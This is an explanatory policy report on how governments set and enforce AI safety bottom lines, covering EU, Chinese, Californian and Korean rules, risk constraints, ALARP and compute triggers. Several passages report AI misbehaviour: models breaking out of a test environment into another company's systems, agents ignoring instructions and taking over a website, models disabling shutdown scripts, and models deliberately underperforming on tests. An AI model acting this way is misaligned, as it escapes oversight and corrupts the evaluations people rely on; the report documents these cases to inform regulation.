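# How governments prevent AI risks and enforce safety bottom lines without blocking development

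## Why governments act before harm occurs, and through which bodies

Governments regulate artificial intelligence to prevent serious harm while allowing its development to continue. Much of this regulation concerns general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks, and especially frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Chinese policy uses the term "safety bottom line" for a degree of danger that no benefit can justify, and other governments set comparable limits under other names. Most of the duties fall on the developer, the organisation that trains a model and makes it available (EU law calls it the provider), and many apply before anyone has been harmed.

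The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by Chinese and foreign experts, reports that some frontier systems already match or exceed human scores on tests of particular tasks, and that AI agents, which plan and act with little human help, are completing longer and longer pieces of work. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking skills, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

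### What the regulator does not know

A developer knows what data went into its model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model scored on internal tests. Governments often lack this knowledge, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, lists the gap among the main obstacles to AI policy. Developers have good reasons for some of the secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property or the security of the model. But outsiders cannot easily check a developer's account, because few can afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading model of their own, and because the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

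Several incidents in 2026 showed how heavily European regulators depend on what companies report, and when. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in both publicly and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces EU rules on models. Even so, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In September, the Commission was investigating an episode from May in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). It had an incident report from OpenAI in that case. For the "RubyGems" incident, a spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé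 un incident de sécurité* that the AI Office knew of the event and was in contact with OpenAI but had not received a formal report. The law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so the missing report does not necessarily mean that OpenAI concealed anything.

Even if developers disclosed everything they knew, governments would still lack some information, because developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. Pre-release test results are a poor guide to how a model behaves in use, and in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. A government that wants to know early what a model will do therefore has to get someone to investigate it, as well as getting developers to share what they already know.

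The problem is worse because the best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The drafters of the EU's AI Act, for example, at first meant to regulate only applications of AI, but ChatGPT's release in 2022 prompted them to add rules on the underlying models (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The Commission could enforce those rules only from August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release.

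### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge gave the classic statement of this timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his argument that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

The two halves have a common cause, which is how widely the technology is used. A young technology has few users and little money invested in it, so its makers can change it easily, but with so few users there is hardly any evidence of how it affects people. Wide use provides that evidence, but it also creates customers, suppliers and habits that make the technology hard to change. General-purpose AI fits this pattern closely. Applications in healthcare, finance and education now depend on a small number of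 models, and repairing a model after deployment disrupts everything that runs on it.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but would still be legislating without evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the resulting choice between acting early and waiting for proof an "evidence dilemma", because early action may be useless or even harmful, while waiting leaves society exposed.

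Collingridge thought people could manage his dilemma by favouring technologies and decisions that they can correct easily, in small steps, as they learn. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) distinguishes two ways out: flexible rules that adapt quickly, and early prediction of the futures a technology may bring. European policy has elements of both. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, calls for them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached. The experts who chaired its drafting also wanted regular reviews of the text, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Neither forecasts nor reviews help much with an irreversible step. For example, a developer cannot recall a model's weights (its numerical parameters)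 after publishing them for anyone to download and run.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

A rule that applies before harm (*ex ante*) binds a developer whether or not anything has gone wrong. It may require tests, documents, registration or a delay. An *ex post* rule applies after an injury or an offence and leads to damages, a fine or a criminal conviction. The main example is tort law, under which victims sue for compensation.

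Liability rules let courts judge harm that has already happened, so they require no forecast. They also deter, since a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But a firm cannot pay more than it has, so once damages would bankrupt it, the prospect of more victims adds no further deterrent. Insurance may not cover the shortfall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks as a different matter. Victims may also struggle to prove who was at fault when a developer, an application builder and a user each contributed to the harm.

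For reasons like these, the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, both discussed in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), argue for design rules, which may prevent harms that a lawsuit could only compensate. Scherer adds that a finished system may be hard to control, but that this does not make its development any harder to direct. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) gives liability a large role in managing frontier AI, but even it accepts that tort law cannot prevent every harm and needs regulation alongside it.

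*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead argues that enforcement after the fact should remain the primary means of policing illicit conduct that AI enables. This is persuasive for ordinary crime, because fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and prosecutors need no new licensing scheme to pursue it. But the paper also holds that frontier developers must help to mitigate major harms, including harms to people who never used the system. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first looks, and depends largely on which harms are in question.

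The World Internet Conference sorts AI risks by urgency and potential consequences. Fast-spreading but localised harms call for quick containment, slowly accumulating harms call for long-term monitoring, and minor, correctable problems can be left to routine management. The case for testing and safeguards before deployment is strongest where harm is both urgent and hard to reverse. Acting early also burdens careful and careless developers alike. Bertuzzi reports that industry critics of the AI Act say it shifts spending from engineers to lawyers. Some advanced models may also reach Europe a few weeks late.

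### The bodies

The Cyberspace Administration is China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, writes many of the technical standards for AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which issued the 2023 rules on generative AI jointly with the Cyberspace Administration, is responsible for both developing and supervising the sector.

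The EU AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities share the enforcement of other parts of the AI Act. The Office draws on a scientific panel and outside safety firms because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, works on testing and standards but does not license models. In 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. California's Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disasters, receives reports of critical safety incidents under the state's frontier AI law.

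The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and publishes research on them. Its first trends report, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems. Although the institute has no regulation to enforce, the chairs of the EU code cited it as an example for the EU to follow, because higher pay and faster recruitment had brought in experts from the leading AI companies.

The World Internet Conference surveyed 24 countries and found that most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance.

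### Which instruments bind

| Date | Instrument or step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | China issues its Interim Measures on generative AI services | Binding |
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Binding, in phases |
| July 2025 | EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties on general-purpose models begin | Binding, but the Commission cannot yet enforce them |
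| September 2025 | China publishes AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Binding |
| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect | Binding |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin | Binding |

Some of the Act's rules do not apply yet. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives new starting dates of December 2027 for rules on certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those on systems inside regulated products.

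Voluntary measures differ in how closely they are tied to binding rules. The EU code is one way to meet binding duties under the Act, so Meta must still meet those duties even though it declined to sign. China's framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese authorities to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Ten days after version 2.0 of the framework came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks, and a third version of the framework followed in September 2026. American federal guidance and British testing have no statute comparable to the EU Act behind them.

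A developer may be subject to several of these instruments at once. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53 and companies' existing policies. This suggests that a single document can meet much of what the EU and California require.

### One model, from training to an incident

A Californian company training a frontier model to sell in Europe has its first European duty during training. Under the current text of the law, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. In practice, the test is mostly based on an amount of computing power. The company may argue that its model is an exception. If it does not notify the Commission, the Commission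 can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. A company that follows the code also runs light evaluations at points set in advance and adopts a safety framework, a written account of how it assesses and responds to severe risks.

The next stage is internal use, when staff test the model and put it to work. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal evaluation, so rules that applied only from release to customers might not have covered it. The code applies throughout the model's life, including development before release.

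The code calls for a full risk assessment before release. The company identifies the risks, analyses them and judges whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It reports to the AI Office but does not need the Office's permission to release the model. A Chinese company launching a generative AI service for the public would generally have to register it with the Cyberspace Administration, a step known as filing. In the United States, CAISI may test a model by agreement with its developer. The federal government has also used laws written for other purposes. Bertuzzi notes that in 2026 export controls forced the withdrawal of an Anthropic model over concerns about its cyber capabilities.

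Once the model is in operation, the company must keep monitoring it, and chatbots built on it must tell European users that they are talking to a machine. The AI Office can request information or access to the model for its own evaluations. The Commission has also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from firms that build on a model, and whistleblower reports, so the office doesn't have to rely on the company alone.

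If a serious incident follows, the company reports it to the AI Office and, where California's law applies, to the Office of Emergency Services. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can then require measures to reduce the risk, impose a fine, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The document describes technical discussions with the company as the Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where discussions are not enough.

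## What counts as a safety bottom line

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains the current official wording of the Chinese idea. Research institutes and companies helped write the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Under its first principle, regulators should encourage innovation, be tolerant of AI research and use, and leave room for trial and error, for example through supervised sandboxes. They should also hold strictly to the safety bottom line and act promptly against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The fifth principle ties the bottom line to human control, which AI must never escape.

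The harms on this list vary widely in severity. A chatbot that leaks one customer's address infringes somebody's lawful rights, while a model that helps to build a biological weapon may threaten human survival. The principle covers both and sets no level of harm for either. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, read the 2025 version more narrowly. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that he took its bottom line to be national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. That version added the principle on loss of control, and Sheehan and Singer also saw growing official concern about the problem in 2025.

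TC260 also calls the promotion of innovation the first priority. This is compatible with a limit that no benefit can override if innovation is what the government tries to maximise and the bottom line restricts how it may do so. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says that there is no fixed balance point between safety and innovation, and that safety measures should become stricter as the risk rises. This makes sense as a policy for whatever the bottom line permits, but applying it to the bottom line itself would allow the benefits of innovation to override the limit.

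A bottom line, such as a limit on mass deaths, also differs from a target because it does not allow for partial success. If a developer wants to cut the share of dangerous requests its chatbot answers from 2% to 1%, and gets to 1.2%, it has mostly met its target.

A red line is narrower than a bottom line because it prohibits one specific use, behaviour or capability. Governments may draw several red lines to protect a single bottom line. For example, in a Chinese television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer described Framework 3.0's prohibitions on certain ways of downloading and using open-source models as red lines. A company can cross a red line without hurting anyone, and a catastrophe can happen in a way that nobody thought to prohibit.

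### The difference in formal terms

Suppose a government is choosing among options for a new model. Let B be the expected benefit of an option and X the harm it causes, which is uncertain. A government that balances costs against benefits picks the option with the highest value of

B − λ × E[X]

where E[X] is the expected harm and λ is the price the government puts on each unit of harm. However high the price, a large enough benefit will outweigh any given amount of harm.

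A bottom line works as a constraint instead. The government still picks the option with the highest B, but only from among those that satisfy

P(X > H) ≤ ε

Here H is the level of harm that must not be exceeded, and ε is the highest probability of exceeding it that the government will accept. Setting ε to zero would rule out almost everything, because nobody can show that the chance of exceeding H is exactly zero.

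Here is an example with invented numbers. H is 1,000 deaths, ε is 1 in 10,000, and λ is $10 million per death. A disaster would kill 100,000 people.

| Option | Benefit | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths | Benefit minus priced harm | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the model's weights | $60 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $59 billion | No |
| Offer it as a monitored service | $40 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 5 | $39.95 billion | Yes |
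| Do not release it | $0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | Yes |

Publishing the model weights scores highest on the weighted sum. But its risk is ten times the limit, so the constraint rules it out and the monitored service is chosen instead.

Raising the price of a life from $10 million to more than about $211 million would make the weighted sum favor the monitored service too. But if the benefit of publishing doubled to $120 billion, the price would have to rise to about $842 million to give the same result, while the constraint would give it without any adjustment.

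Because the constraint applies to each decision separately, it can allow the total risk to grow too high. If a hundred developers each run an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 100. To limit the total risk, a government therefore has to set the limit for each release much lower than the risk it is willing to accept overall.

### How laws and proposals state the line

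Article 5 of the EU AI Act states its limits by use. The original eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* notes. They cover:

- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping
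- inferring emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions
- live facial recognition by police in public places

Some of these have exceptions. For instance, police may use live facial recognition to look for certain missing people or to prevent an imminent terrorist attack.

A 2026 amendment brought the list to ten, by the count in *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* The additions cover sexual images of children and intimate images of people who have not consented. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* explains that they prohibit systems intended to produce such images. They also prohibit systems for which such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

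The ban is absolute for an app built to undress people in photographs. A general image generator is a harder case, because users may get it to produce the same pictures even if its maker intended it for advertising or art. Its legality depends on whether its safeguards are adequate, so a regulator has to judge how much precaution is reasonable, even when enforcing a red line.

California describes the harm instead of the use. Under State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

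- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version gives the threshold as more than 100 people, so legislators halved the number during drafting. Neither number is a natural boundary between ordinary accidents and catastrophes.

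The definition appears to leave out some harms far above its financial threshold. If criminals use a model to steal $2 billion through thousands of unconnected frauds, there is no single incident. If a human hacker closely directs a model through one attack that does $2 billion of damage, the attack has human oversight, so it does not fit the second category either.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what large developers must assess, plan for and report on. The law does not forbid anyone to create such a risk, and developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In the terms of the formula, California has specified H but not ε. "Foreseeable and material" suggests some minimum probability, but the law does not give one.

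Other proposals focus on what a model can do or how it behaves. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a list of red lines in Beijing in 2024. The scientists said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek power inappropriately, assist with weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive its own makers. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which public figures and organisations launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. It left the choice to governments but gave examples of behaviours, such as self-replication, and uses, such as putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons.

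The most sweeping proposal is an American bill that has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that legislators Sanders and Casar published before introducing the bill, defines superintelligence as either a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that someone could easily modify to reach human-level performance would also count. The ban would be permanent, while a separate pause on advanced AI development would last until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

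On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. That term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, which is close to what the sponsors call superintelligence. If Brockman was right, the first definition might have put a product already on the market under the permanent ban.

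Framework 3.0 adds a line based on human control. This covers dangers that nobody has listed in advance, but it is hard to say when humans have lost control. TC260 describes reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to carry on with a task, and of others that broke out of test environments and into real systems. Models have already crossed the line, at least in tests, if control means that they obey every instruction to stop, but not if it only means that a person can switch off the computers, which was still possible in these cases. The fifth principle does not specify which meaning applies.

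### Weng's proposal

In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at China's Central Party School, proposes a way to design institutions around a bottom line. He uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor for the kind of AI disaster that a bottom line should prevent. He argues that ordinary risk management deals with how a danger develops and what damage it does. He wants to add an earlier stage that examines who or what creates the danger, and a final stage that deals with effects on later generations.

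The first part of Weng's design is transparency. Independent auditors would trace how a system reaches its decisions, using standard methods that do not require the company to publish its source code. Systems would show users what they are about to do and why, and developers would keep records of data from collection to deletion. Weng proposes this because AI errors often build up from small faults at several stages, so it may be impossible to find one responsible party after an accident.

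Prevention, the second part, includes a safety threshold, planning for the worst case and backup systems. For example, a city that uses AI to run its services would keep a simple offline version to maintain water and electricity. Critical systems would have a physical cut-off that does not depend on the software. Weng wants planners to treat the worst case as certain to happen, however unlikely it seems. This is reasonable when deciding whether to install a cut-off, but it would not work as a rule for releasing models, because hardly any model would meet the constraint if every imaginable disaster were assigned a probability of 1.

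Weng also thinks a fixed threshold will fail, either because it is so cautious that it holds back the technology or because it stops protecting people when conditions change. He proposes continually recalibrating it using data on the system, its surroundings and past incidents. But the people who adjust the threshold can also loosen it when it becomes inconvenient. To guard against this, Weng proposes outside review of the reasons for each change and compensation for users who lose out. A government could go further and fix H and ε by law, so that only the technical tests for them change.

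The third part, blocking, is meant to stop today's AI from passing on energy costs, ethical problems and social disruption to future generations. Weng's measures include public rankings of how much electricity AI products use and quotas for human work in restaurants and nurseries. There may be good arguments for some of them, but they stretch the idea of a bottom line very far, since a restaurant that misses its quota does not cause harm comparable to Chernobyl. Weng would also class any model that can write code on its own as high-risk and require monthly audits. Most current general-purpose models can do this, so his category would cover far more than the most dangerous systems.

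### The case for fixed lines

The argument for a fixed line starts with harms that compensation cannot undo, such as deaths. Weng adds that automated systems can act too fast for anyone to step in, as when a self-driving car misreads its sensors and acts on the mistake within a tenth of a second.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, so irreversibility alone is not enough to define a bottom line. For example, a patient may die while waiting for a drug that AI could have helped discover. The argument from irreversibility is much stronger for harms so large that society could not recover and learn from the mistake. This is a reason to set H high rather than treat every permanent loss as a breach.

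A more practical objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Even for simple, repeatable failures, a developer would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. Catastrophes cannot be studied through repeated trials. This is a serious problem for the formula, but it is at least as serious for cost-benefit analysis, which requires the same probabilities and also a price for the harm. Governments can test for a stand-in, such as whether a model gives expert-level help with a weapon, but they must then judge how the stand-in relates to the actual probability of disaster.

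Supporters of fixed lines also argue that competitive pressure weakens case-by-case balancing. The benefits of releasing a model now are obvious to the company, while the harm is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people. A rival's release gives the company even more reason not to wait. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would also pause. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said he favours trying to slow down if other countries do the same. Both statements appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They show that both men think it is hard to slow down alone, though they don't prove that competition has led either company to make a bad safety decision.

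A fixed line helps with this only if it is precise enough to bind people. A company under pressure can interpret "under human control" generously, and so can a government that wants its companies to win. The line also has to apply to competitors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, supports creating an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent, unilateral US ban. The bill would partly address this by directing the government to seek international agreements, but until other countries sign, the ban would bind only those within reach of American law.

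Finally, a clear line is easier to check. An inspector can find out whether a company sells an app that digitally undresses people in photos more easily than they can judge whether the app's benefits exceed its harms. The advantage is smaller for limits on capabilities, because the inspector has to rely on tests, and TC260 notes that some models deliberately underperform on them.

The features that are easiest to check may also be common in ordinary systems. This is the main objection to the American bill, as introduced, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill would ban superintelligence and any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to hack into computers. The sponsors said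 in their own press release that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies are developing now. It adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, which makes unclear definitions more dangerous for developers.

The sponsors may have intended some of this, since they want to pause advanced development and presumably mean to affect today's leading models. But the text as Reason quotes it does not seem to distinguish a system that runs a whole research programme from one that automates a small part of it, such as writing and running routine experiments. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The current bill uses that term once without defining it. A narrower ban would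 need a definition, and ideally a test with a stated threshold, such as how much of a research project a system can complete without human help.

### Tolerable risk in other industries

Nuclear and industrial regulators have long combined a fixed limit with balancing. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out this approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Risks above an upper limit are intolerable whatever the benefit, except in extraordinary circumstances. Risks below a much lower level are broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company may carry on only if it keeps the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

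The Executive suggested an upper limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It considered risks below about 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable. It also proposed that a risk of 50 or more deaths in a single event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. This limit specifies both H and ε. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same number of people, but it counts serious injuries as well as deaths and doesn't specify a probability.

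Under a "reasonably practicable" standard, a company must take a precaution even if the cost exceeds the benefit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk the precaution would remove. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway gave way, the English Court of Appeal held that the employer had to prove this disproportion.

ALARP corrects a flaw in the simple constraint, which gives no reason to reduce a risk that is already within the limit. In the earlier example, suppose the developer could earn an extra $20 million by weakening its monitoring, but this would double the risk of disaster from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. The simple constraint would still allow the change, and would even favor it because the benefit is higher. But the change would add five expected deaths, or $50 million at $10 million each. Under ALARP,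 the developer would have to keep the stronger monitoring, even if it cost somewhat more than $50 million.

The numerical limits are harder to transfer to AI. Engineers can estimate a reactor's accident rate partly from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other components, but a frontier model has no comparable parts and its successor may behave differently. The duty to reduce risk further is easier to apply, because a regulator can ask which additional safeguards a developer considered, what they would have cost and why it rejected them, even if nobody can quantify the total risk. But this duty cannot replace the upper limit, because a developer could still justify rejecting a safeguard by showing that it was too expensive.

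## Which developers and systems the duties cover

The only way to tell whether a model crosses a bottom line is to examine it. Examination is expensive, and most AI systems, such as spam filters, could not cause a disaster, so governments don't require it of every developer. Instead, they choose a trigger, a measurable feature that brings a developer or system under a duty.

A trigger determines which models the duties cover, whereas a risk threshold is the level of risk or capability above which a developer may not release a model, or may release it only with stronger safeguards. If a model exceeds a trigger but turns out to be harmless, the developer has lost only the cost of assessing it. If a dangerous model falls below the trigger, the rules may not require anyone to assess it. Missing a dangerous model is usually the worse mistake, which is a reason to set triggers low when the duties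 are light, but a poor reason to do so when the duty is a long wait for a licence.

### The triggers in use

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 operations in training | General-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk |
| EU | Use in a regulated product or a listed area | High-risk systems |
| California | More than 10^26 operations in training | Frontier developers |
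| California | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 operations in training, plus other criteria | High-performance AI |
| South Korea | Use in areas such as energy, healthcare, hiring and lending | High-impact AI |
| China | Influence on public opinion or capacity for social mobilisation | Generative AI services for the public |

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The figures are totals for all of training, although the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives the Korean figure as a rate per second.

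The EU's legal test, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, is whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", as judged by benchmarks and other technical tools. Compute is a proxy for these capabilities, so a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria for designation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the number of businesses and people using the model.

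A much lower threshold helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. According to a compliance guide from SAIG, the Commission's guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate content such as language or images. Models between the two thresholds have lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright.

California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and the statute, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. A company counts as a frontier developer from the start of training if it intends to use that much compute. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about its models and report critical incidents. Those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar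 year must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks.

South Korea's decree designates systems trained with at least 10^26 operations as "high-performance", according to Cooley (2026). A draft notice added risk-based criteria, according to the law firm Baker Botts. As Stimson Center points out, a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, and then two sets of duties apply.

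The EU's high-risk rules depend on what a system is used for, so they can apply to a very small model. CMS's *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines* describes two categories: AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, and AI for listed uses that can significantly affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The listed uses include screening job applicants and scoring people's credit. A use is easier to observe than a training run, but companies have found the categories hard to apply. In 2023, the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 business systems under the draft law. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%. The Commission consulted on guidelines for this classification in 2026.

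In China, the main trigger for these duties is a service's potential to influence the public. Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures requires a security assessment and filing for generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". A 2018 regulation on internet services lists forums, chat rooms and livestreams as examples of such services, and includes any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to act. A weak chatbot open to everyone can easily meet this description, but the Measures don't cover a powerful model that a company uses only for its own biological research, because they exclude systems not offered to the public.

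Newer Chinese rules cover a type of service, human-like AI companions. They took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm bulletin 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The draft, 国家互联网信息办公室's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public. It would have required a security assessment once a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

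### Estimating training compute

Developers rarely publish their compute, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the developer trains the model. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

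Take a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is 3.6 times the EU trigger but 36% of California's. The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 2 × 10^12 parameters in total, using that total in the formula would give 1.8 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above both triggers.

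The formula also leaves out most of the computation done after the initial training. If the developer spent another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26 and California's law would apply.

A developer can make the same estimate from its hardware before training starts. If it has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% of capacity, they perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second in total. At that rate, the initial run takes about 52 days and passes the EU trigger after about two weeks.

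### How China's framework grades risk

TC260's Framework 3.0 grades risk by application setting, level of intelligence and scale, and matches the response to the grade instead of using a single cut-off. The same model is more dangerous when it controls valves in a chemical plant than when it drafts advertisements (setting), when it can act without approval than when it only makes suggestions (intelligence), and when ten million people depend on it than when ten do (scale). Compute is not one of the three factors, though it may affect a system's level of intelligence.

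The 2025 version already used these factors. It had five levels, which SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. In July 2026, TC260 published a draft standard that would turn the idea into a procedure. As China Briefing describes it, a developer or operator first classifies an application by its setting, task and capabilities, including how autonomous it is. It then grades the application on one of five levels, by how likely and how severe the harm would be. The strictest applicable level decides the overall grade.

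For example, if a bank's chatbot presents a low risk to computer systems and people's physical safety but a major risk of spreading false information, its overall grade would be major. An average would hide the one serious problem. The drawback of the strictest-level rule is that the more domains an assessor considers, the more likely a system is to get a high grade, and the draft lists risks in five domains, from computer security to ethics.

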